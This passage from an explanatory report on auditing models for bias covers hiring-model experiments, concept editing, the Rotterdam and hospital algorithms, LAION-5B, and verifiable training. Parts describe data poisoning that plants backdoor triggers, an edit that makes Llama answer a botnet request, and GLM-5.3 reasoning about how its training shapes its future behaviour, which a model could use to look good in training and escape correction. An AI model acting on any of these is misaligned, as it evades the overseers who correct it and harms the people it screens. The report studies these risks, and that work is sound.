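The gaps were hard to predict. When the prompt included Meta's details, the race gap disappeared if the closed models had to write a sentence or two of reasoning before answering, but it came back when they were also told to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Readers could not have detected the bias from the reasoning alone, because it never mentioned race or gender. Claude 4 Sonnet reached opposite decisions on 63 CVs depending on the name and pronouns. In one case, it described Tamika Williams's government experience as transferable but rejected Todd Baker, who had the same career, partly for lacking experience at a modern technology company.

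The experiment tested only four instructions, so another wording might work. But an instruction that works when an employer tests it on a simple prompt may fail once somebody adds a paragraph about the company.

### Setting race and gender to a neutral value

The internal repair is affine concept editing, which Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose introduced in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) to control whether a model refuses a request. It relies on the observation that a model often represents a concept as a direction in its activations. Karvonen and Marks applied it to race and gender in four steps.

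1. They ran the model on short artificial scenarios, such as credit decisions, that differed in the person's race or gender. For each layer they averaged the activations for each group, which gave two lists of numbers, r₊ and r₋.
2. They subtracted one average from the other, divided each number by its standard deviation so that highly variable ones would not dominate, and scaled the result to length 1. This is the direction u.
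3. They calculated where each group's average lies along u and took the midpoint, b = ½(r₊·u + r₋·u), as the neutral value.
4. While the model read a CV, they replaced every activation h with

h′ = h − (h·u − b)u

Here h·u is the activation's value along the direction u. The formula sets that value to b and leaves everything at right angles to u unchanged. Karvonen and Marks did this for race and gender together, at every layer and every token.

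Suppose an activation has only two numbers, which vary equally, so that the division in the second step makes no difference. If the group averages are (15, 20) and (9, 12), their difference is (6, 8), which has length 10, so u = (0.6, 0.8). The averages lie at 25 and 15 along u, and b is 20. Now take one CV under two names:

| | First name | Second name |
|---|---|---|
| Original activation | (19, 17) | (13, 9) |
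| Value along u | 25 | 15 |
| Change needed to reach 20 | subtract (3, 4) | add (3, 4) |
| Edited activation | (16, 13) | (16, 13) |

The model can no longer distinguish the two versions. In a real model, a name also affects activations in other ways, so the versions become more alike but not identical.

Ordinary steering, which adds the same vector to every activation, would shift both versions equally and leave the difference between them unchanged. Setting the value along u to zero would remove the difference, but both activations in this example would become (4, −3), and zero is far from the usual values of 15 to 25. Marshall and colleagues found that zeroing made one model produce gibberish, and Karvonen and Marks found that it left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

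Nobody needs to know which group the model favours to make the edit, because it sets both groups to the same value. The same kind of edit can also make a model answer harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. When Marshall and colleagues set the refusal direction to its non-refusing value, Llama 3 8B began to answer a request for help with building a network of hijacked computers.

### What the repair achieved and what it cost

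After the edit, the gaps in the four open-weight models were typically under one point and always under 2.5. Karvonen and Marks derived the directions from artificial scenarios, so success on real CVs suggests that the directions capture race and gender fairly generally. They contrast their result with Nguyen and Tan's earlier attempt on two small open models, which removed about half of the bias and worked poorly on prompts in a different format.

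To check for damage, the researchers gave the models MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and compared the share of all candidates each model would interview.

| Model | MMLU score, before and after | Interview rate with realistic details, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% → 79.8% | 39.7% → 32.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7% → 75.2% | 79.6% → 79.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3% → 76.2% | 83.1% → 86.7% |
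| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2% → 69.5% | 53.5% → 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in interview rates mainly to the correction of bias, but that can't fully explain the increase for Gemma 3 12B. Raising the lower group to the level of the higher one would close a 12-point race gap and add six points to the average rate. Doing the same for a gender gap of that size would add another six. The rate rose by 13.5 points, so the edit probably also made the model more lenient towards everybody. An employer would have to adjust its cut-off afterwards. Neither test shows whether the edited model still picks the best-qualified candidates.

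The experiment also did not compare editing activations with fine-tuning. Editing activations worked where four instructions did not, but fine-tuning might have worked too, and some closed services have offered it to customers.

### Anonymised CVs

Employers often try to prevent bias by removing names, which anyone can do with a closed model. Karvonen and Marks tested this by replacing the names with membership of a university's alumni network. Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, suggested a Black candidate, and Georgetown and Emory suggested a White one. The models again favoured the candidates whose university suggested they were Black. The edit, still using directions from the artificial scenarios, also reduced this gap, which is some evidence that race caused it and not just the universities' reputations.

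Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested subtler clues on a much larger scale. They wrote CVs for 100 jobs in Singapore and made 40 variants of each by adding languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian men or women. The 4,100 CVs, including the originals, had no names, and 18 open and closed models judged them.

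The models could usually identify a candidate's ethnicity and gender, scoring at least 0.93 for ethnicity and 0.91 for gender on a scale where 1 is perfect. Candidates' languages revealed their ethnicity. When Tan and colleagues removed languages along with the other clues, one model's score for ethnicity fell from 0.97 to 0.13. The models inferred gender from a combination of activities, volunteering and hobbies. They tended to rank Chinese and Caucasian men highest and Malay and Indian women near the bottom.

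Some of these clues may be relevant to the job, as a robotics club might be for an engineer. Tan and colleagues reply that the ranking was similar across very different occupations. In the four models they checked, the version with the Chinese-associated language won most often even when language was the only difference.

An employer could delete hobbies and languages too, but would lose information that some jobs require. The internal edit might avoid that loss, though nobody has tried it on these CVs. Karvonen and Marks edited only one direction for race, between Black and White, and covering four ethnic groups would require several directions. An edit that hides ethnicity might also hide that a candidate speaks Tamil, which matters if the job is to answer calls in Tamil.

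### How the choice of measure changes the result

Tan and colleagues used two ways of judging the same CVs. In one, the model chose between a CV with added details and the original without them, so a fair model would prefer each about half the time. In the other, the model scored all 41 versions for each job, and a fair model would give them equal scores. The gap between the best- and worst-placed groups averaged about six points either way. But distance from the fair result, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.20 for the direct choices and 0.70 for the scores. In the scoring test, a group had a CV among the top scorers for only 30% of jobs on average, when it should have had one for every job. Small differences in score can therefore exclude many equally qualified people from a shortlist without producing a large gap between groups. (Not all of this distance is ethnic or gender bias, because a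 model may also like one hobby more than another.)

Averages can also hide bias. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications with distinctively Black and White names. Llama 3.1 8B made different decisions on the two applications in about 15% of pairs, but the overall gap between Black and White names was only three points because most of the differences cancelled out. Part of that 15% may be a reaction to any change of name, whatever race it suggests, but this is still unfair to the rejected candidate.

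Opposite biases can also cancel out across occupations. If a model favours men by ten points when hiring doctors and women by ten points when hiring nurses, and each job has the same number of applicants, the average gap is zero. In *DSO*, Monteiro Paes, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) therefore average the size of each occupation's gap and ignore its direction, which gives ten points here. They found that existing steering methods often reduced the overall gap but widened the gaps within occupations. Their own method learns its edits by trial and error, with a reward for countering whichever stereotype the model follows in each occupation. Karvonen and Marks used only CVs from information technology, so they did not test whether affine concept editing has the same problem.

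An employer that equalised interview rates for men and women could still offer women less if it used a model to estimate salaries. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five models to estimate salaries for 2,484 CVs in male and female versions. All five gave the male versions higher estimates, by 1.0% to 2.8%. Much of the gap came from wording the researchers had added, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women, but in some models a male name, title and pronouns raised the estimate even when the descriptions were identical.

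### Later tests of the bias and of internal repairs

The bias that Karvonen and Marks found varies widely between models. Gao and colleagues tested models with a shorter prompt that left out company culture and anti-bias instructions. They found that GPT-3.5, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.1 points. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names, and nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no significant gap for race or gender. A fix that an employer tested on one model may therefore be unnecessary or inadequate for the next.

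Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, reused the hiring task on three small open-weight models and found no significant difference in hiring rates between groups. But inside the models they found a direction associated with expertise, and candidates' values along it differed by race and gender. Pushing activations towards the novice end cut Gemma 2 9B's hiring rate from 78% to 53%, so the direction can affect decisions. The group differences might be an early sign of a bias that a different prompt would expose, or they might be harmless, since the study did not show that they ever changed who got hired. Karvonen and Marks had looked for similar signs in the models they tested, with suggestive but inconclusive results.

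Two other papers give reasons to test an internal repair widely before using it. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* reports that steering against stereotypes worked as intended in models straight from pretraining, but in fine-tuned models, the kind employers generally use, it mainly suppressed unrelated outputs. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) found that reducing one bias can worsen others. Karvonen and Marks did not check whether their edit changed how the models treated older or disabled applicants.

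### Who can make the repair

Questioning was enough to find the bias in closed and open models alike. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, even automated the search, using CVs from Karvonen and Marks's dataset. A language model read 30 of the applications, guessed which features might affect decisions, and helped produce pairs of CVs with and without each feature. In all seven models they tested, four of them closed, this exposed at least one gap in race or gender, of roughly three to five points, that the model's reasoning seldom mentioned. (The models did cite race or gender in some other tests, so their reasoning is not always as uninformative as Karvonen and Marks found.)

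Karvonen and Marks measured bias in GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude but could repair only the Mistral and Gemma models, because the edit has to change activations while the model runs. An employer with an open-weight model and someone who can write the code could do the same. A customer of a closed model can use only outside measures, such as the instructions that proved unreliable in this experiment. *Test-Time Fairness and Robustness in Large Language Models* looks for better methods that need no retraining, on the grounds that only wealthy companies can train the leading models.

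Editing a closed model is no harder technically, but it requires the developer's permission. The developer has the weights and could make the repair itself, or offer it as a setting that customers switch on. Anthropic, where Marks works, had already tried something similar. In *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), its researchers strengthened or weakened 29 features inside Claude 3 Sonnet and measured the effect on a standard test of social bias.

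Strengthening a feature for considering multiple perspectives lowered the score for age bias by 17% and for disability bias by 7%. But strengthening a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" raised gender bias by 10% and age bias by 13%. Moderate changes did little damage to the model's general knowledge, while larger ones could make the model unusable. The researchers concluded that the method might not yet be reliable enough for targeted changes. However, they added a fixed amount to each feature, whereas Karvonen and Marks later set features to a neutral value.

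If the developer of a closed model adopted the later method, outsiders could not inspect the edit, but they could rerun the paired CVs to see whether the gap had disappeared.

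## What do training data and deployment records reveal that weights do not?

The hiring models reacted to names, so changing the names exposed the bias. Such a test finds nothing if a model never sees a person's race but its developer trained it to predict the wrong outcome, which puts one group at a disadvantage. Reading the weights may not help either, because the model can predict that outcome accurately. The evidence is then in the training data, or in records of what happened to the people the model assessed.

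Two well-documented examples involve older prediction models, which turn a table of facts about a person into a score. A third involves a public dataset used to train several image generators.

### A health algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

Many American hospitals use risk scores to choose which patients with complex illnesses get extra help, such as dedicated nurses. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined a widely used commercial algorithm that produces such scores.

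The researchers worked with a large academic hospital that used the algorithm, and had no contact with the manufacturer until they had finished. They had records on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. These contained the insurance data that went into the algorithm, the scores it produced, and the patients' later diagnoses, laboratory results and costs. The researchers also knew the training target, the quantity the algorithm had learned to predict, and did not need the algorithm's weights for their analysis.

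The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3%. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised Black patients' share of the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

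The cause was the training target. The algorithm predicted how much a patient would cost in the following year, and hospitals treated this as a measure of how ill the patient would be. Let R be the risk score, C the patient's cost in that year and H the number of active chronic conditions, and let E stand for an average. For costs, the algorithm came close to

E[C | R, Black] = E[C | R, White]

At the median score, for instance, Black patients cost $5,147 on average and White patients $4,995. An auditor who checked only whether the algorithm predicted its target equally well for both groups would have passed it. For illness, however,

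E[H | R, Black] > E[H | R, White]

Both statements can be true because Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Suppose two patients each have four chronic conditions, and the White patient will cost $10,000 and the Black patient $8,200. An accurate cost prediction ranks the White patient higher, so the Black patient would have to be sicker to get the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty makes it harder to reach a doctor even with insurance, and that distrust and discrimination also reduce the care Black patients receive.

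The weights would not have exposed this harm. The manufacturer had left race out of the inputs, so an auditor had no entry for race to change. The weights would have shown that diagnoses, medicines and past bills affected the score, as they should in a prediction of cost. To see the harm, the researchers needed a measure of illness that did not depend on the bills.

People in the industry knew the training target. A Society of Actuaries review had judged ten leading algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted cost. But outsiders rarely had records linking each score to the patient's later health. Obermeyer and colleagues had such records but could not publish them because they contained protected medical information, so they released their code with an artificial dataset that imitates the real one.

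The hospital's records also showed that doctors did little to correct the algorithm, which could not have been learned by inspecting the algorithm alone. For patients above the 55th percentile, doctors saw additional information and could recommend enrolment. Of the patients who eventually enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random enrolment within each band of scores would have made the figure 18.3%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Enrolling the patients with the worst predicted health in each band would have raised it to 26.9%.

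To test a fix, the researchers trained three new algorithms on the hospital's data, changing only what each was trained to predict. The table describes the 3% of patients each algorithm scored highest.

| Training target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
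| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients, at a modest loss in predicting cost.

After the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated their analysis on its own data for 3,695,943 patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new prediction target that combined health with cost cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. That result comes from a test on existing records, not from hospitals using the new version, which the researchers and the manufacturer hoped to deploy later in an improved form.

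This was a closed commercial product, and the people who found the fault had a customer's cooperation. The case strongly supports giving auditors the outside-the-box access that Casper and colleagues call for, but it is weak evidence for publishing weights.

### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

In 2017, the Dutch city of Rotterdam began using a model built with the consulting firm Accenture to rank about 30,000 welfare recipients by their supposed risk of fraud. The city investigated roughly the top 1,000 each year. Some investigators searched people's homes, and even small errors could lead to cuts in benefits.

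Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, and the magazine WIRED took nearly two years to obtain far more of this system than outsiders usually see. They asked dozens of cities for similar material, but only Rotterdam handed over its model.

| Material | How the journalists got it | What it let them do |
|---|---|---|
| Training code, list of variables, internal evaluations and staff handbook | Through their first information request | See how the city prepared its data and how accurate it thought the model was |
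| Trained model | After months of negotiation | Calculate scores for real and invented people |
| Training data | By accident | Compare groups of real people and see who was missing |
| Whether each person had broken the rules | The city refused | Nothing |
| How the city had chosen each person for investigation | The city refused | Nothing |

Rotterdam had withheld the training data on privacy grounds and sent charts of each variable instead. The journalists found the individual records, without names or addresses, in the code behind the charts. The city later said this should not have happened and asked them to delete the data. Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm*, an earlier account, covers the period before this discovery, when the newsroom's data scientists could complete only a partial audit.

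The model contains 500 decision trees, each a series of up to nine yes-or-no questions about a person. Together they use 315 facts and produce a score between 0 and 1. Rotterdam's code classified the top 10% of scores as high risk, and the journalists did the same.

They tested for bias in two ways. First, they compared the scores of real people in the training data, asking whether

P(high risk | woman) = P(high risk | man)

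A difference here might arise because women in the data also tend to be younger, or to have children. So the journalists made two copies of the whole dataset, set everyone's gender to female in one and male in the other, and compared the results. This asks whether

P(high risk | woman, c) = P(high risk | man, c)

where c stands for all the other facts about the person. It is the same idea as giving one CV two names, applied to each of the 315 facts in turn.

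Changing everyone from male to female raised the average score by almost 0.02, about twice the difference between real women and men, so other facts about the women in the data must have partly offset the effect of gender. Parents were heavily overrepresented in the high-risk group, but making everyone the parent of one child increased the numbers only slightly, so most of the difference came from other facts associated with having children.

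Ethnicity was not among the 315 facts, but about 20 of them concerned language. When the journalists set everyone's Dutch skills to poor, the model classified 2.2 times as many people as high risk as when they set everyone's skills to good. They also changed several facts at once, and giving everyone the details of a migrant mother produced more than five times as many high-risk scores as giving everyone those of a single Dutch man.

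The journalists mainly needed the trained model for these comparisons. They repeated their tests on artificial records designed to resemble the training data and got mostly similar results. Other findings depended on the data and documents.

Youth raised the score more than any other characteristic. The training data showed how little evidence the model had for this. It covered 12,707 people, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), a republication of the joint article. People under 27 make up nearly 7% of the city's welfare recipients, so there should have been about 880 of them, but there were only 52. With the model alone, the journalists could have measured the penalty for being young, but they could not have known that it rested on so few cases. (The charts that Rotterdam meant to send would probably have been enough to show this, so a city can disclose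 some of the relevant evidence without releasing anyone's records.)

Rotterdam also converted caseworkers' written comments to 1 if there was a comment and 0 if there was none. "Shows desire to achieve results" therefore had the same effect on the score as "shows no desire to achieve results". The trained model receives only the 1 or the 0, so nobody could discover from it that the city had discarded what the comments said. The manual for caseworkers did not mention that the model would use their comments.

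The model was meant to find people who broke the rules, but the journalists could not establish whether the groups with higher scores broke them more often. If the model flags 11% of women and 9% of men, it may be exaggerating the risk for women or reflecting a real difference. To find out, the journalists needed to compare the scores with the results of investigations, which the city refused to release.

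Even those results might have misled them. The city chose some people for investigation at random, but others because of anonymous tips or because they belonged to a category it was checking that year, such as men in a particular postcode. About half of the people in the training data had broken the rules, compared with about 21% in a random sample. If the city investigated women mostly because of accurate tips and men mostly at random, the data would make women look less honest than they were. Only results from the random sample would have settled the question.

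Rotterdam accepted the general finding of bias and said it had reached similar conclusions in its own tests. The city had already suspended the model in 2021, after changing the variables four times and receiving a critical outside review, so the journalists' work did not cause the suspension. Their work did let the public see how the system worked. The Markup's *It takes a small miracle to learn basic facts about government algorithms* (2023) points out that this came six years after the city started using the system.

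### Abuse images in LAION-5B

In the LAION case, outsiders could get the data without asking anyone for it. In 2022, the German non-profit LAION released LAION-5B, a list of about 5.85 billion links to images on the web, with captions. Developers used parts of it to train several image generators, including Stable Diffusion 1.5, whose weights anyone could download.

In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory published *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*. Thiel used LAION's own labels to pick out images that were likely to be explicit, then compared them with digital fingerprints of known child sexual abuse material (CSAM), so nobody had to look at the images. This identified 3,226 suspected entries, of which outside organisations confirmed 1,008. The true number was probably higher, because many links no longer worked and fingerprints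 match only images that somebody has already reported.

Even so, 3,226 entries are fewer than one in a million. Nobody would have found them by browsing, and the weights of Stable Diffusion could not have revealed them. An image generator can combine things it has learned separately, so an abusive output does not prove that the developer trained it on abusive images. Thiel had to search the training data, which was possible because LAION had published it. Outsiders cannot run the same search on a developer's private data.

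LAION withdrew the dataset at once. It compared the dataset with lists from child-protection organisations and removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 from Thiel's report. In August 2024, it released the cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion links. Anyone with an old copy could compare it with the new one and remove the same entries.

Cleaning the dataset did not change models that developers had already trained on it. Thiel had recommended withdrawing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 unless they had safeguards. Runway, which had released Stable Diffusion 1.5, took it off Hugging Face in August 2024, but other users uploaded their own copies. Thiel thought the illegal images had probably had some influence on such models, but how much is uncertain. Even without those images, a model can combine what it has learned about children and about sexual activity from separate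 images. People were already using open models to make abusive images, and removing a few thousand links from the dataset could not prevent that.

### Why published data is hard to check

Thiel's search succeeded because child-protection organisations had already compiled fingerprints of the images. Searching for an unknown fault is much harder. Even a small modern language model such as OPEN-1B, released in September 2026, comes with 332 million training documents. One person looking at each for ten seconds, without a break, would need about 105 years. Automated tools can search for particular words or known images, but somebody has to decide what to search for.

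The data may also have changed since the developer used it. Some developers publish web addresses instead of the texts or images themselves. Zingg and colleagues note that the content at these addresses can disappear and that an attacker may be able to replace it with something harmful. An auditor who follows the links may see something different from what the model was trained on.

Material planted deliberately in training data is harder to find than accidental contamination. An attacker can use it to create a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until it encounters a certain trigger. In a CV-screening model, for example, an otherwise meaningless phrase might guarantee an interview. Attackers can do this without access to the developer's computers by posting the material on websites from which developers often collect text.

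In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor that made models produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase. About 250 poisoned documents were enough for every model they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, although the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In a collection the size of OPEN-1B's, 250 documents would be fewer than one in a million.

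Those documents might not look suspicious either. Attackers can encrypt the harmful content so that the model decodes it only when it meets the trigger. Zingg and colleagues also cite a theoretical result that a backdoor can be impossible to detect, even with full access to the weights. And if someone finds a planted document, they may be unable to prove who put it there, since a dishonest developer can say it came from the web.

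Publishing data also carries legal risks. Anyone can search an open dataset for copyrighted texts or personal information, and Zingg and colleagues report that uncertainty about the law has already made developers publish less. Developers who publish make their mistakes easier to find, while others can keep similar mistakes hidden. Fully publishing records like those in the hospital and Rotterdam cases would expose patients and welfare recipients, so giving auditors controlled access is more realistic.

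### How OPEN-1B links the data to the weights

A dishonest developer could publish a clean dataset but train on that data plus 250 poisoned documents. If someone retrained the model on the published dataset and got different weights, the difference would not prove the deception, because retraining almost never reproduces a model's weights exactly, even on the same data.

The weights differ partly because computers round numbers. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.004 to 1.00, it rounds the sum back to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 gives 1.00 again. But if it first adds the two small numbers to get 0.008 and then adds 1.00, it rounds 1.008 to 1.01. Different processors add long lists of numbers in different orders. Each discrepancy is tiny, but training involves so many calculations that build on earlier ones that the final weights do not match.

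In *OPEN-1B* (2026), Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues describe a way round this. They work for Gensyn, which develops systems for training AI across many computers and so has a commercial interest in verification. They wrote software that does every calculation in the same order and rounds it the same way on different kinds of processor. It also fixes the order of the training documents and derives every random choice from a single published number.

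They then trained a language model with 1.6 billion weights on 400 billion tokens, in 80,957 steps. At each step, the computers processed a batch of text and adjusted the weights. Gensyn published the training data and code, a copy of the weights saved every 100 steps, and a hash for each step. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the code.

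To check a step, someone starts from a published copy of the weights, runs the training code on the same text, and hashes the result. If Gensyn secretly added a document at that step, the hash will not match. The check works on ordinary graphics cards, Apple computers and conventional processors.

A complete check is too much work for one person. The original run used 48 powerful processors for nearly 28 days, so one processor alone would need more than three and a half years. Donaghy and colleagues want many volunteers to check different steps. If the volunteers check 1,000 of the 80,957 steps at random, they have only about a 1.2% chance of including a single altered step. To be certain that nobody tampered with the run, they would have to check every step.

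The method also made training take about five times as long as it would have with standard optimised software. Partly for this reason, the team used only a tenth as much text as Ai2 used to pretrain OLMo 2 1B, and OPEN-1B averaged 25.4 on a set of standard tests, against 31.9 for Ai2's model. Zingg and colleagues consider this kind of verifiable training workable for models with about a billion weights, but not yet efficient enough for the leading models. Auditors of OPEN-1B also have to rely on Gensyn's proprietary software for the calculations.

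Donaghy and colleagues write that their method does not remove bias, but lets an auditor be "absolutely certain which biases may be present". That claim of certainty is too strong. A completed check would prove that the weights came from the published text, but nobody can predict from 400 billion tokens exactly what a model will learn about, for example, applicants with foreign names. The check would also not expose a backdoor that somebody had planted in the published text. It covers only pretraining, and faults can also enter at later stages.

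If a developer published all of a model's training text, auditors could treat a search of it as evidence about the model. If they looked for a suspected cause of bias and found nothing, the cause could not be in text the developer had kept private.

### Tracing an answer back to the training data

An auditor needs both the weights and the training data to find out which training texts caused a biased answer. In *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues hope that tracing a bias to particular parts of the data would let developers label or correct those parts before training the next model.

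The simplest way to connect a model's answer to its training data is to search the data for the same words. *OLMoTrace* (2025), by Jiacheng Liu and colleagues at Ai2, describes a tool that compares an answer from one of the institute's Olmo models with the trillions of tokens in its training data. Within seconds, the tool highlights phrases that appear in both and shows the training documents that contain them.

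These searches show that some answers are less original than they look. In one example, a model's calculation for a problem about combinations appeared word for word in its training data. A phrase in a fantasy story it had written also appeared in a piece of fan fiction. Users can also search for a factual claim, read the documents that contain it and judge whether they are reliable.

However, a match does not prove that the document caused the answer. The model might have produced the same phrase without that document, especially if the phrase is common. An exact search would also miss most bias. If a model gives lower scores to applicants with certain names, the data may contain no sentence saying that it should.

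Other methods estimate influence directly. They calculate how training on a document would change the weights, and whether that change would make the answer more likely. In the simplest version, the influence of a document z on an answer a is roughly

influence(z, a) ≈ ∇L(z) · ∇L(a)

where L is the model's error on a text and ∇L lists how that error changes with each weight. If the two lists point in similar directions, reducing the error on the document also makes the answer more likely.

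In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2025) applied a refined influence-tracing method to a model with eight billion weights. They searched more than 160 billion tokens for texts that had helped the model answer factual questions. The most influential texts often did not state the fact in question. An ordinary keyword search was better at finding texts that stated it, but those texts had less effect on the model's answers.

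Reasoning is even less likely to have a single source. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2025) examined which training documents influenced two models from the company Cohere as they answered factual questions and simple mathematical problems. The most influential documents often contained the answers to the factual questions but rarely those to the mathematical problems. For the mathematical problems, the models drew instead on documents that showed how to solve similar ones, such as code for calculating a slope.

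If bias works in a similar way, a model that marks down certain applicants may have learned to do so from thousands of ordinary texts, and deleting the few most influential ones would not remove the bias. Tracing a fault to its training data is more useful when the fault has a narrow source, such as a false statement the model copied or test questions that leaked into the data.

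## How many people examine open models, and where do their findings go?

People find faults in published weights and data only if they examine them, and nobody knows how many people do. Miller and colleagues point out that people use open models all over the internet, with no central place to collect figures. Download counts help little because they don't distinguish people who test a model for bias from people who use it to write emails.

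### What it takes to run a large model

To run a model at a useful speed, its weights have to fit in the memory of the graphics processors (GPUs). Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, estimate that running a model takes about 20% more memory than the weights alone. For a model with N billion weights, each stored in b bits, the memory in gigabytes is therefore roughly

M ≈ 1.2 × N × b/8

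Developers often publish weights at 16 bits each. Users can round them to 8 or 4 bits to save memory, at some risk of changing the model's behaviour.

| Size of model | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | 17 GB | 8 GB | 4 GB |
| 70 billion weights | 168 GB | 84 GB | 42 GB |
| GLM-5.2 (753 billion weights) | 1,807 GB | 904 GB | 452 GB |

A model with 7 billion weights runs on one good gaming graphics card, but Z.ai's GLM-5.2 needs more than 100 times as much memory. GLM-5.2 uses only about 40 billion of its weights at a time, according to *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (Willison, 2026). This saves computation but not memory, because the next token may need different weights.

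Even at 8 bits per parameter, GLM-5.2 would need the memory of seven Nvidia H200 processors (141 GB each), which in practice means a server with eight. Solaiman and colleagues put the early-2025 price at about $32,000 per processor, so the eight processors alone would cost about $256,000.

Repairing a model can take far more memory than running it. Solaiman and colleagues report that fully fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3.1 405B takes 3.25 terabytes, or about eight bytes per weight. At the same rate, GLM-5.2 would need about six terabytes, the memory of 43 H200 GPUs. Other methods use less memory by training only a small number of weights, but they may not work as well.

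Most of the models in Miller and colleagues' survey were less than a tenth of GLM-5.2's size. Nearly 90% of the papers had at least one academic author, and about half had one from a company. Academics may be overrepresented because they publish more, but they are also the least likely to own a server that can run GLM-5.2, since industry owns most of the computing power for AI.

Research groups can rent processors instead of buying them. If each processor costs $3 an hour, eight cost $576 a day, which many groups could afford for a week of tests but not for a year of trial and error. Otherwise, they can study a smaller model and hope that the larger one has the same faults.

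### Release and practical access

Solaiman and colleagues distinguish between releasing part of an AI system and making it accessible. Release means people are allowed to have it. Access also depends on whether they can afford to run it, whether they have the skills and software, and whether it does what they need. For example, if a developer publishes training code that depends on software only its own staff have, hardly anyone can run it.

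A closed model can be more accessible than an open one in this sense, because anyone can prompt it through a website. Many companies also run open models for paying customers, which makes black-box tests cheap. At the early-2025 prices in *Beyond Release*, using GPT-4 to read 100,000 pairs of CVs, each CV 1,000 tokens long, would cost $2,000. Using DeepSeek v3, an open-weight model, would cost $54 on DeepSeek's own service.

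But a hosted copy may allow only black-box access, so a researcher who wants to record internal activity still needs a suitable server.

### Who examined the GLM models

Some organisations do have the hardware. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, finished its evaluation of GLM-5.2 22 days after Z.ai released the weights. CAISI downloaded the model from Hugging Face and ran the 8-bit version on its own cloud servers, according to its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). It then reproduced two of Z.ai's published test scores to check that it had set the model up correctly.

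CAISI's results cast doubt on Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7% on a test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language. The test was unpublished, so the answers could not have been in the training data. CAISI also tested GLM-5.2's safeguards and its resistance to hijacking, for which Z.ai had published no scores.

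Most of this testing needed only black-box access, and CAISI tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through online services. Because CAISI had the weights for Z.ai's model, it knew exactly which version it was testing, and Z.ai could not see the questions or filter the answers. CAISI warns that testing through a hosted service might give different results, especially for safeguards.

To measure the closed models' abilities, CAISI used versions with some safeguards switched off, because refusals would hide what the models could do. The public cannot get these versions, and outsiders without them may be unable to finish their tests. SaferAI, a non-profit, could not complete its hacking test of Claude Opus 4.7 because the model refused so many tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or sensitive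 biology tasks that SaferAI set.

SaferAI did not need GLM-5.2's weights to count refusals, since anyone who can send the model requests can do that. Its result looks more alarming than CAISI's, which shows the value of having more than one examiner. In CAISI's tests, the model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but none of ten longer tasks that involved building an attack with no stated criminal purpose.

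In October 2026, two researchers at Apollo Research unexpectedly found that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, occasionally discussed its own training in its written reasoning. They noticed this while reading transcripts of standard tests (Højmark and Newman, 2026, *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*). In some cases, the model considered whether a bad action now might be reinforced and become more likely later. It seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developer wanted. But a model with harmful goals could use the same reasoning to behave well in training and so avoid being corrected.

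This discovery depended on reading the model's reasoning, not its weights. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read all the text it produces, but some closed services show customers only a summary of the reasoning. The developer of a closed model could show outsiders the full text without releasing the weights.

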